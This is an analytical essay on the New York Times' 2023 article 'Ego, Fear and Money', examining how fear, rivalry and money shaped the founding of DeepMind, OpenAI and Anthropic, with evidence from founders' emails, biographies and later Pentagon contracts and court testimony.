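# "Ego, Fear and Money": the New York Times' 2023 account of how the AI labs began

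## What does the article say, and how was it reported?

"Ego, Fear and Money: How the A.I. Fuse Was Lit" is a long New York Times article about the founders of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the quarrels that drove them apart. The newspaper published it on 3 December 2023, about two weeks after the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) follow DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers started. All three set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. The reporters argue that the people most afraid of this technology decided to build it themselves, and that distrust among them turned the effort into a race.

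Four reporters wrote the piece. Cade Metz covers AI and had already written *Genius Makers*, a book about the researchers who brought it into Google and Facebook. Karen Weise covers Amazon and Microsoft, Nico Grant covers Google, and Mike Isaac covers Facebook and Silicon Valley, so together they regularly covered most of the big companies in the story. The emphasis on character is typical of Metz. In an interview for Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, he traced today's AI to a small group of researchers with their own personalities and rivalries.

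The article opened a series on modern AI. The Times ran a "Who's Who" of the field and a report on governments' slow response to AI's harms alongside it. *The race to dominate A.I.* (Weise and Metz, 2023), a newsletter from the same week, summed up the findings.

### The story

Metz and colleagues open with a party in 2015, but their chronology starts in 2010, when Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist, and two colleagues wanted money to build AGI and few people were interested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who warned about the technology's dangers, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into the new company, DeepMind, and Elon Musk invested later. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students trained a neural network, a program that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to recognise objects with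 surprising accuracy. They then auctioned themselves to the technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis concluded that DeepMind could not stay independent and sold it to Google for $650 million, on conditions that included an independent ethics board.

In July 2015 Musk fell out with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, over whether AI would destroy humanity. Later that year Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit. Musk tried to take control of it in late 2017, failed, and left in February 2018, withdrawing his financial support. Altman turned to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models (neural networks that learn from text and can write it), disliked how commercial OpenAI was becoming. He was among about 15 people who founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the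 end of 2022, and Google rushed to release a rival called Bard.

The article's last big scene before ChatGPT takes place at Microsoft founder Bill Gates's house near Seattle. Gates had told Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive, that he doubted large language models could work. He would stay sceptical until one did something that required critical thinking, such as passing an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take. Five months later, on 24 August 2022, they came back with the unreleased GPT-4. Brockman gave it 60 multiple-choice questions. Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher and former medallist at the international biology Olympiad, graded the answers and found one mistake.

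Gates had already told this story in *The Age of AI has Begun*, a 2023 essay that the human-resources association SHRM carries on its site. He gives the same score, 59 out of 60, but other details differ. He puts the challenge in mid-2022 and the demonstration in September, less than five months later. He also says he was excited about OpenAI's progress when he set the test, while the reporters describe him as doubtful. He could have been both, since he expected the task to take two or three years. Still, his doubt makes the scene more dramatic, and the reporters give no source for what he said at the first dinner.

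### The central claim and its rivals

Metz and colleagues describe a "brain-stretching paradox" in which the people who say they are most worried about AI are among the keenest to create it. This claim can be laid out as an argument in four steps.

1. The founders feared that advanced AI could do enormous harm, up to the destruction of humanity.
2. They thought that nobody could stop the technology, or that other people would build it badly.
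3. So they built it, believing that they alone could make it safe.
4. They did not trust one another with it either, and each falling-out produced another lab and a faster race.

The article states the first and third steps explicitly. The fourth is clearest in the newsletter, where Weise and Metz write that "each schism created more competition". The second step has the least support, although the argument depends on it, because without it the natural response to fear is to stay away from the work or campaign against it. The closest support is Musk's wish to counter Page and a remark by Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, that the goal was to "mitigate the downsides", not to pause development, but neither is an argument that AI was coming regardless.

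The wording of step 1 also shifts. The line under the headline states as fact that these people "were most afraid". The body of the article describes them as people who "say they are most worried" and who also want to "enjoy its riches". The newsletter keeps the hedge. The difference matters because the hedged version would be true even if the founders had been lying.

The reporters also treat people worried about AI as one movement. Yudkowsky, they write, was a leader among people "who called themselves Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists". These are two groups with overlapping memberships. The Rationalists are the online community around Yudkowsky, which argued early that advanced AI could turn on its makers. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and much of their movement's early thinking concerned charity. William MacAskill, one of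 its founders, argued in a 2013 paper that a person might do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. Many effective altruists later came to worry about AI. Treating the two groups as one gives the story a single line of descent from Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel in 2010, to "the effective altruists at Anthropic" a decade later, but the reporters don't establish a connection that direct.

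Suleyman holds that the founders' fear was sincere and their response consistent with it. In his view, the benefits were huge, so the job was to build the technology and limit the harm. Altman's early writing fits this account. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The post is hard to explain as promotion, since nobody had such a product yet, though it may have appealed to a rich donor with the same worry.

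A more cynical view is that talk of extinction is marketing, or a way to steer regulators. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and rules about distant dangers may not restrict today's products. Critics on the left have argued this, as have the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance. Yann LeCun, whom Mark Zuckerberg hired to run Facebook's AI lab, has made the argument about regulators. But the executives with the most to sell have mostly played down the danger, including Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

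Ordinary commercial competition would explain much of the story, even without fear. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for Hinton's team as they might have bid for any scarce asset. Weise and Metz quote an internal email that a Microsoft executive wrote after ChatGPT came out, saying it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things the company could fix later. Some of the founders also explain each other's actions this way. Amodei, for example, complained that the Microsoft deal pulled OpenAI in a commercial direction.

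All of these could be true of different people, or of one person in different years. The best evidence for telling them apart would be what the founders wrote privately before they had anything to sell, and what they gave up for safety. The Times quoted no private correspondence from the labs' founding years.

### How the reporters knew

Metz and colleagues spoke with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, including two guests at the 2015 party where Musk and Page quarrelled. Hassabis, Suleyman, Altman, Hinton, Brockman and Jeff Dean of Google all speak on the record. Page does not, and the reporters quote Musk's view of the quarrel only from a later occasion they do not identify. They had documents for the bidding in Hinton's auction. Seven other claims rest on unnamed sources, and the reporters give the number of sources for each.

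| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion in 2023 | Two |
| Baidu's $12 million offer to Hinton and his students | Three |
| Google's and Facebook's pursuit of DeepMind by the end of 2012 | Three |
| The ethics board's meeting at Musk's company SpaceX in August 2015 | Three |
| Musk's plan to take control of OpenAI in late 2017 | Four |
| Musk's announcement to OpenAI's staff that he was leaving | Three, all present |
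| An attempt by Amodei and others to get OpenAI's board to push Altman out | Five |

The same person may be a source for several rows, so adding up the numbers could count some people more than once. Readers also can't tell whether the five people in the last row were Altman's allies or Amodei's. The claim in that row has the most sources and is the only one of the seven with a denial, which came from an Anthropic spokeswoman.

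The article gives no source for many of its other claims, including the $650 million price, Facebook's higher offer to DeepMind's founders, the founders' attempt to break away from Google in 2017, and most statements about motive. The reporters write, for example, that DeepMind's founders "wholeheartedly believed" they were uniquely placed to protect the world, and that Musk built his own lab because he thought Page was wrong and was angry at losing DeepMind. These statements may be fair summaries of long interviews, but as written they are the reporters' inferences.

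On 10 December the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* printed a shortened version, Metz and colleagues' *Ego, fear and money* (2023). It includes the claim, attributed to five unnamed sources, that Amodei's group tried to push Altman out, but it leaves out Anthropic's denial, so the claim appears uncontested. It also cuts most of the ethics board story. It keeps the founders' demand for a board and the setting of the first meeting, but not what the members argued about or the fact that they never met again. It omits the sentence about Amodei's group fearing that OpenAI's new backers would put commerce ahead of safety, which makes their departure look more like a disagreement about business.

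### Reception

Most of the public response concerned J. Edward Moreno's companion piece, "Who's Who Behind the Dawn of the Modern Artificial Intelligence Movement". It listed twelve people, all men: Altman, Amodei, Gates, Hassabis, Hinton, Musk, Nadella, Page, Thiel, Yudkowsky, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman. The technology journalist Kara Swisher replied on X that she had "binders" of women to suggest, starting with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Lifeboat's *AI experts are roasting the NYT list of 'who's who' in AI* (2023) preserves her post.

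Li was the obvious omission. A VentureBeat columnist pointed out that she had created ImageNet, the collection of images that made Hinton's 2012 breakthrough possible, and reported that she had shared Swisher's post without adding much. The main article does not mention Li or ImageNet either, though it gives a whole section to Hinton's auction. The women who appear in it are Musk's wife, a safety researcher whose blog post it quotes, the researcher who graded the biology test, and the Anthropic spokeswoman.

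The complaint spread and continued into 2025. An article in The Conversation placed the list in a long history of women's absence from accounts of computing. Moradi's petition, *We Demand The New York Times to Update the AI Influencers List*, asked for a correction and suggested names, though its "list of women in AI" included Yoshua Bengio and Judea Pearl, who are men. In March 2025 the think tank Brookings published *Recognizing the (un)Hidden Figures in AI*, which cited Moreno's list and gave its own list of women in the field. None of this coverage mentions a reply from the Times.

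TechCrunch's *The women in AI making a difference* (2024) disputed the article's history, objecting that the AI boom began long before Musk sat next to Page at a mansion, with academics, regulators, ethicists and hobbyists working in relative obscurity. The objection is a little unfair about dates, since Metz and colleagues trace neural networks to the 1950s, but it is strong about emphasis. Reporters who tell the history through founders and investors are likely to explain the race by what those people felt, and to present the researchers whose results made the race worth running mostly as talent to bid for. Critics did not otherwise dispute the article's central claim or its sourcing.

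The New York Times Company reports in *Commitments and Contingent Liabilities*, a note to its accounts, that it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. The lawsuit is relevant to judging the paper's treatment of OpenAI. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether training AI on news articles is fair use, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

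The article concludes that OpenAI "had beat the effective altruists at Anthropic", that most observers thought Google had lost the race, and that Musk was "nowhere to be found". OpenAI had indeed won over the public first, and ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users when the article appeared. But the verdict on the race has not held, since in late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. Musk had also announced his own lab, xAI, in July 2023, almost five months before the Times published. The reporters left this out, although it would have fit their thesis, because Musk had fallen out with both Page and Altman and was now founding another lab.

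## Did fear of AI shape DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google?

DeepMind is the hardest of the three labs for the article to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a reaction to an existing lab, but when Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, almost nobody else was trying to build AGI, so people who feared the technology could have chosen not to build it.

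### The founders and their first investors

Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, had met Eliezer Yudkowsky years earlier. Metz and colleagues don't name Legg, but they report that one of Hassabis's colleagues used this connection to get the founders speaking slots at Yudkowsky's annual conference on the singularity, the supposed moment when intelligent technology escapes human control. Peter Thiel helped fund the conference and invited its speakers to a party at his house in San Francisco.

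Hassabis had prepared for that party for a year. He knew Thiel loved chess, so when Yudkowsky introduced them, Hassabis talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight instead of asking for money. Thiel invited the founders back the next day. They pitched to him in his kitchen, and Thiel and his firm agreed to invest.

Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear of AI. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the Economist's magazine *1843*, recounts a talk he gave at the 2009 singularity conference. He said that the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline, and that he worried more about the singularity taking too long to come than about a robot uprising. Thiel was DeepMind's main early backer, investing £1.4 million of the £2 million it raised.

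Elon Musk fits the article's claim better. Hassabis met him about two years later, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised, and got a tour of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not considered that danger, and the reporters write that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology's creation. Walter Isaacson tells almost the same story in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) and puts the investment at $5 million.

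Fear of AI brought DeepMind some of its money. The exchange is weaker evidence of what Hassabis himself feared, because he was raising funds at the time. He had talked about chess with Thiel before he talked about threats to humanity with Musk.

Suleyman saw no contradiction between fearing AI and building it. His argument about limiting the harm makes sense for someone joining a field that is already advancing, but it doesn't explain why starting a company in 2010 was safer than not starting one, unless AGI was coming anyway.

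In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the Rationalists' online forum, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. The article doesn't mention the interview, though it is some of the best evidence for the article's account of DeepMind, because Legg was speaking to a small audience of enthusiasts when DeepMind had no product and few people outside the field had heard of it. His forecast also supplies a premise the article mostly leaves out, that somebody would build AGI whatever DeepMind did.

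Hassabis usually gives a different reason. In Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, he says he wanted to understand the biggest questions in philosophy and physics, and thought that building AI "would be the fastest route" to answering some of them. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, gives a similar account. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy humanity depends on in its war against an alien species in Orson Scott Card's novels. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, so the biography partly reflects how Hassabis sees himself.

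The same review describes Hassabis's early idea that a single team should build AGI for safety's sake. The plan partly reflects fear of AI, since one careful team with no rivals could take its time, but it is also a convenient belief for someone who wants to lead that team.

On this evidence, fear shaped how the founders meant to build AGI more than why they wanted to build it. Hassabis would probably have tried even if he had thought the technology harmless. It seems unlikely that he or Legg would have started a company out of fear alone, without wanting AGI to exist.

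### The Hinton auction

By the end of 2012, the cost of hiring researchers had become a problem for DeepMind, one that had little to do with safety. Yu Kai, a researcher who had recently joined Baidu, had noticed the image-recognition results that Geoffrey Hinton and his two students published that autumn, and Baidu offered the three $12 million to come to Beijing. Hinton refused, but the offer made him wonder what they were worth. The reporters write that he was not especially driven by money, but he had a neurodivergent child and wanted financial security.

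Hinton held an auction during the field's annual conference, at a casino hotel on Lake Tahoe, and ran it from his room with his laptop on an upturned bin. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind took part, but DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft left once the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction. The bids were still rising, but he and his students wanted to work for Google.

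Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the auction, according to the article, he decided that he had no choice but to sell. The sums involved support that conclusion. Google had just paid about fourteen times as much for three people as DeepMind had raised at the start, and DeepMind had bid in the auction itself and learned that it could not compete.

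The sale doesn't fit easily with the article's thesis. Hassabis saw safety as a reason to stay independent. He sold because he needed money to keep up, and he attached conditions to the sale to try to keep some of the control he was giving up.

### The sale and its conditions

DeepMind's founders asked any buyer to accept two conditions. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not agree to the conditions, so DeepMind sold to Google.

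If that is right, the founders gave up money for the sake of safety, which is much better evidence of sincerity than anything they said. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* also reports that Hassabis turned down more money from Facebook. But a founder with no worries about safety might also have chosen Google, which had enormous computing power, already had an AI lab, Google Brain, and now employed Hinton. Larry Page had also seen DeepMind's program play Atari games and was keen to buy the company.

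The article leaves out Musk's attempt to prevent the sale. Isaacson writes that Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013 and tried to put together a rival bid with Luke Nosek, an investor in DeepMind. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Hassabis, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. The omission matters for the article's chronology because Musk already distrusted Page's control of AI well before the birthday-party quarrel that opens it.

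Sources give different prices for the sale. The article gives $650 million and *1843* gives $600 million. When the news broke in January 2014, the technology site Re/code reported $400 million and The Information reported more than $500 million. British newspapers reported £400 million, about $660 million at the time, so the article's figure may be a conversion from pounds. These differences don't affect the argument, because even at the lowest price Google paid about nine times what it had paid for Hinton's team.

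The dates matter more. According to the article, Google and Facebook were pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. The auction took place that December, and the sale became public more than a year later. The Information reported that Facebook's talks took place in 2013. The accounts would all fit if early approaches led to a year of negotiation. In that case, the companies became interested around the time of the auction or before it, and the auction was probably one of several reasons for Hassabis's decision.

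### The one meeting of the ethics board

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page came with Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Musk also attended, along with the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival. DeepMind's founders said that they were pressing ahead and that they knew the technology carried serious risks.

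Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He argued that AI could greatly increase disinformation and replace countless jobs, and that the public would blame Google. He said Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work, through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

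Three of the six guests the reporters name ran the company that the board was supposed to check, and only Ord was an ethicist, so the board was far from the independent body the founders had demanded. The article is about people who feared that AI would destroy humanity, but the argument it reports from Suleyman's presentation at this meeting was about jobs and who should pay for the losses. A commercial company could cause those harms with AI much weaker than AGI.

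The board never met again. Isaacson's account of the meeting agrees, and adds that Musk left thinking the board was worthless. The article doesn't explain why the board ended. Mallaby's biography suggests a reason, judging by the LessWrong review, which describes what Musk and Hoffman did next as a "double-cross". Both men had heard DeepMind's plans in August, and by the end of the year they were backing OpenAI, a competing lab. Google would have had good reason not to invite them back, but that doesn't explain why it failed to find other members.

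### The attempt to leave Google

According to the article, DeepMind's founders grew more worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and in 2017 they tried to break away. Google raised salaries and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and "they stayed put".

Parmy Olson, who reported on the negotiations for the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and in her book *Supremacy* (2024), describes something longer and more serious than that wording, which suggests that Google bought the founders off. The founders wanted a new legal structure, partly modelled on those of nonprofits, because they thought that a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. One version was a "global interest company", with duties to the world as well as to its owner. The talks went on for years, and DeepMind's staff learned only in 2021 that Google had ended them. People who cared mainly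 about pay would hardly have kept negotiating for so long after the raises. They might still have wanted independence for its own sake, as founders of acquired companies often do.

Hassabis later decided to redirect the energy that went into "trustless negotiation" to building trust with Google, according to a summary by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher. The summary, reproduced in the July 2026 LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes Hassabis as saying that "safety isn't about governance structures".

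### The ban on military use

The other condition lasted longer. Time, in a 2025 profile of Hassabis, describes it as a clause in the sale contract that quietly disappeared over several corporate restructurings. In 2018 Google adopted AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance, but these gave DeepMind less protection than the clause had, because Google could rewrite them whenever it liked.

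Google did so in February 2025. Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that the benefits must still substantially outweigh the risks and that "our values and our intent has not changed". By then Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, according to Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. When Time asked, he denied having compromised to keep his access to Google's computing power.

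In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and described it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes that included warfighting and intelligence.

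Google went further on 27 April 2026, when it amended its contract to cover classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) reports that the new terms allow "any lawful government purpose" and that classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. A spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Critics replied that such language is not legally binding. Even if Google honours that language, it is far narrower than the 2014 condition,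 which excluded all military use.

More than 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, organised a separate petition asking the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose it, and over 250 of his colleagues signed. Turner also wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff, but Turner heard nothing useful before Google signed the deal. He resigned, and in July 2026 published his account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed. Turner points out that Hassabis signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and later co-wrote the post that removed the weapons ban from Google's principles.

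Kirsch calls the Pentagon contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's decision to rely on trust. The test is fair because by 2026 neither of the two conditions was protecting DeepMind's technology, and the main safeguard left was Hassabis's own influence inside Google. That influence has since shrunk. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reports that he gave up the title of chief executive on 5 August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads DeepMind, answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and employees see the change as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

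## Did the quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page lead to OpenAI?

OpenAI suits the article's thesis better than DeepMind does, because its founders set out to stop a company they distrusted from building AGI first. Metz and colleagues trace that distrust to an argument about AI between Musk and Larry Page in July 2015, in front of guests at Musk's birthday celebration at a resort in California's wine country. Page looked forward to people merging with intelligent machines, and to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later said this was "the last straw". Some weeks later he met Sam Altman and others for dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley, and in December they announced OpenAI.

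Musk has since made a stronger claim under oath. On 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he dated the conversation to 2015. According to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*, this was the part of his testimony that animated him most. It also helped his case, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying a charity, and the betrayal seems worse if the charity was founded to protect humanity. Neither report includes a reply from Page, so the story of the insult still comes from Musk and from guests at the party.

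### The dates

The lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts have made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Each side had reasons to release some emails and not others, so the published emails are an incomplete record of what the founders thought, though they are much better evidence of when things happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
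| 2013 | The quarrel, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk |
| Late 2013 | Musk tries to stop Google from buying DeepMind |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman sends a plan for the lab, and Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| July 2015 | The quarrel, according to the article |
| Some weeks later | The dinner at the Rosewood |
| 11 December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI |

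If the article has the date right, the quarrel came too late to have led to OpenAI. Altman had proposed the lab more than five weeks earlier, and Musk had already agreed to a plan for it. Musk's birthday is 28 June, so even a party on that day would have come four days after he agreed to the plan. Big Think also puts the quarrel in the summer of 2015 and says the idea for OpenAI originated at the Rosewood, which the emails rule out.

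A quarrel in July could still have made Musk more committed. In June Altman asked whether Musk would do anything beyond helping to govern the lab, and suggested monthly visits. By November Musk was offering to cover most of its budget if nobody else would. The quarrel may explain some of that change, but his disappointment with the ethics board meeting in August may also explain some of it.

If the quarrel took place in 2013, as Isaacson says, it could have helped lead to OpenAI. Musk would have fallen out with Page over AI, tried to keep DeepMind away from him a few months later, and been ready to say yes when Altman wrote in 2015. But the two men seem to have stayed friends after 2013. According to Fortune (2023), Page said in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. They may well have argued about AI more than once, and later retellings may have combined the arguments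 into one.

On either date, the proposal came from Altman, who had no part in the quarrel, so the quarrel can explain at most why Musk accepted. His acceptance mattered a great deal because he brought money and fame and offered to call hesitant recruits himself. But the rival he worried about in his emails was DeepMind. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote in February 2016, adding that it would be very bad news if the lab won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His worries about Page and DeepMind overlap, since Page owned a large share of DeepMind's parent company, but Musk's sworn explanation makes the origin of OpenAI sound much more personal than his emails do.

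### Altman's argument for building AGI

In his email of 25 May, Altman expressed the belief that the article's argument most lacks, that nobody could stop the technology. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, while the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up.

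This is private evidence from before OpenAI had anything to sell, and it closely fits the article's central claim. But Altman's argument has a large gap. Even if AGI was inevitable, a second serious project wouldn't necessarily make it safer. A new competitor could make Google hurry, and Altman didn't say why his group would be more careful than DeepMind, whose founders had also started out worried about safety.

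The plan Altman sent in June offered a partial answer. The lab would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with widely distributed power seemed the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the lab and decide what counted as the good of the world: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This was an odd way to distribute power, because five rich men from the technology industry would make the hardest decisions.

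Altman also had a letter calling for AI regulation, and he proposed holding it back until the lab was running. Founders who were mainly afraid of AI might have released the letter first. Altman may have thought it would carry more weight from people who were building the technology, and he did expect more people to support it once the lab was running, but the order suggests he cared more about starting the lab.

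OpenAI's founders had been telling interviewers that they would share their work openly so that no single company could control AI. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that this strategy would not solve the safety problem and might "increase the risk to the world". The correspondent pointed to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

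Musk forwarded the email, and Ilya Sutskever, the former Google researcher who led OpenAI's science, replied within the hour. He explained that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so fast that nobody has time to correct it. It argued that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computing power to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the technology. It was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right policy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

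The reply addresses publishing but not racing, since the founders could stop sharing their research and still push DeepMind to go faster. The reply also makes Musk's later complaint that OpenAI abandoned openness harder to accept, because he had agreed in the lab's first month that it would have to become less open. The founders did not keep this reservation entirely secret, as Greg Brockman told a *Wired* fact-checker that March that OpenAI might withhold dangerous technology.

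### The money and the nonprofit

Metz and colleagues write that OpenAI began with "hundreds of millions of dollars" in backing, which is true of the money promised. On 22 November 2015, Musk told Brockman and Altman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote, and he promised to cover whatever others did not provide. To Vima also reports that Musk pledged the largest share of up to $1 billion.

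OpenAI received much less than $1 billion in donations. It says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, though at the trial both sides used a figure of about $38 million for Musk. The founders had chosen the $1 billion figure partly to impress recruits and the public, so the article's phrase repeats the lab's early publicity.

Some of the money went into bidding for researchers. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team. OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 a year each, and the next day it raised every salary by $100,000. So OpenAI had made AI research more competitive within a day of its launch.

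The article also says that Musk initially wanted a nonprofit, but his emails are mixed evidence for this. On 20 November 2015 he told Altman that the proposed structure didn't "seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. Less than three weeks later he was drafting the public announcement, which described a nonprofit free of any obligation to make money. OpenAI (2024), published while the company was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, quotes the November email under a heading that says he questioned the nonprofit from the start. That is accurate but selective. Musk's objection was about how the lab would pay its staff, and he went on to fund the nonprofit. The nonprofit was Altman's idea, which Musk accepted and then promoted.

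### The struggle for control

In 2017 the nonprofit struggled with the cost of computing. Sutskever reported in June that a competitive lab now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before. In July he asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware in all. A lab funded by donations was unlikely to raise that much, and Musk, Brockman and Sutskever soon agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, which Musk called "the triggering event".

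They then disagreed about who would run the company. Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 per cent of it, according to messages between Brockman and Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis. He wanted to appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would together appoint three. According to OpenAI's account, he also insisted on being chief executive, and his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on 15 September.

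Musk described the plan more mildly. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to perhaps 16 people and his influence fell to a quarter. Brockman and Sutskever doubted that his control would shrink. On 20 September they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that the negotiation had shown how much control meant to him. He had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it made no sense to prevent that by building a company that could make Musk a dictator.

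Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. They could leave and start something of their own or continue with the nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up.

These emails confirm what the article's four unnamed sources said about Musk's attempt to take control. They also support its claim about distrust better than anything the reporters published, because they show the founders directing at one another the fear that had led them to start the lab. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they couldn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they expected their shares to make them rich, so the email is strong evidence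 of both fear and money as motives.

The founders' 2026 testimony closely matches the emails. Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Fortune, 2026). Altman testified that the other founders thought no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Musk told the court that a company seeking profit could not be safe (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority stake he had asked for, or with his for-profit lab, xAI.

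### Musk's exit and the Microsoft deal

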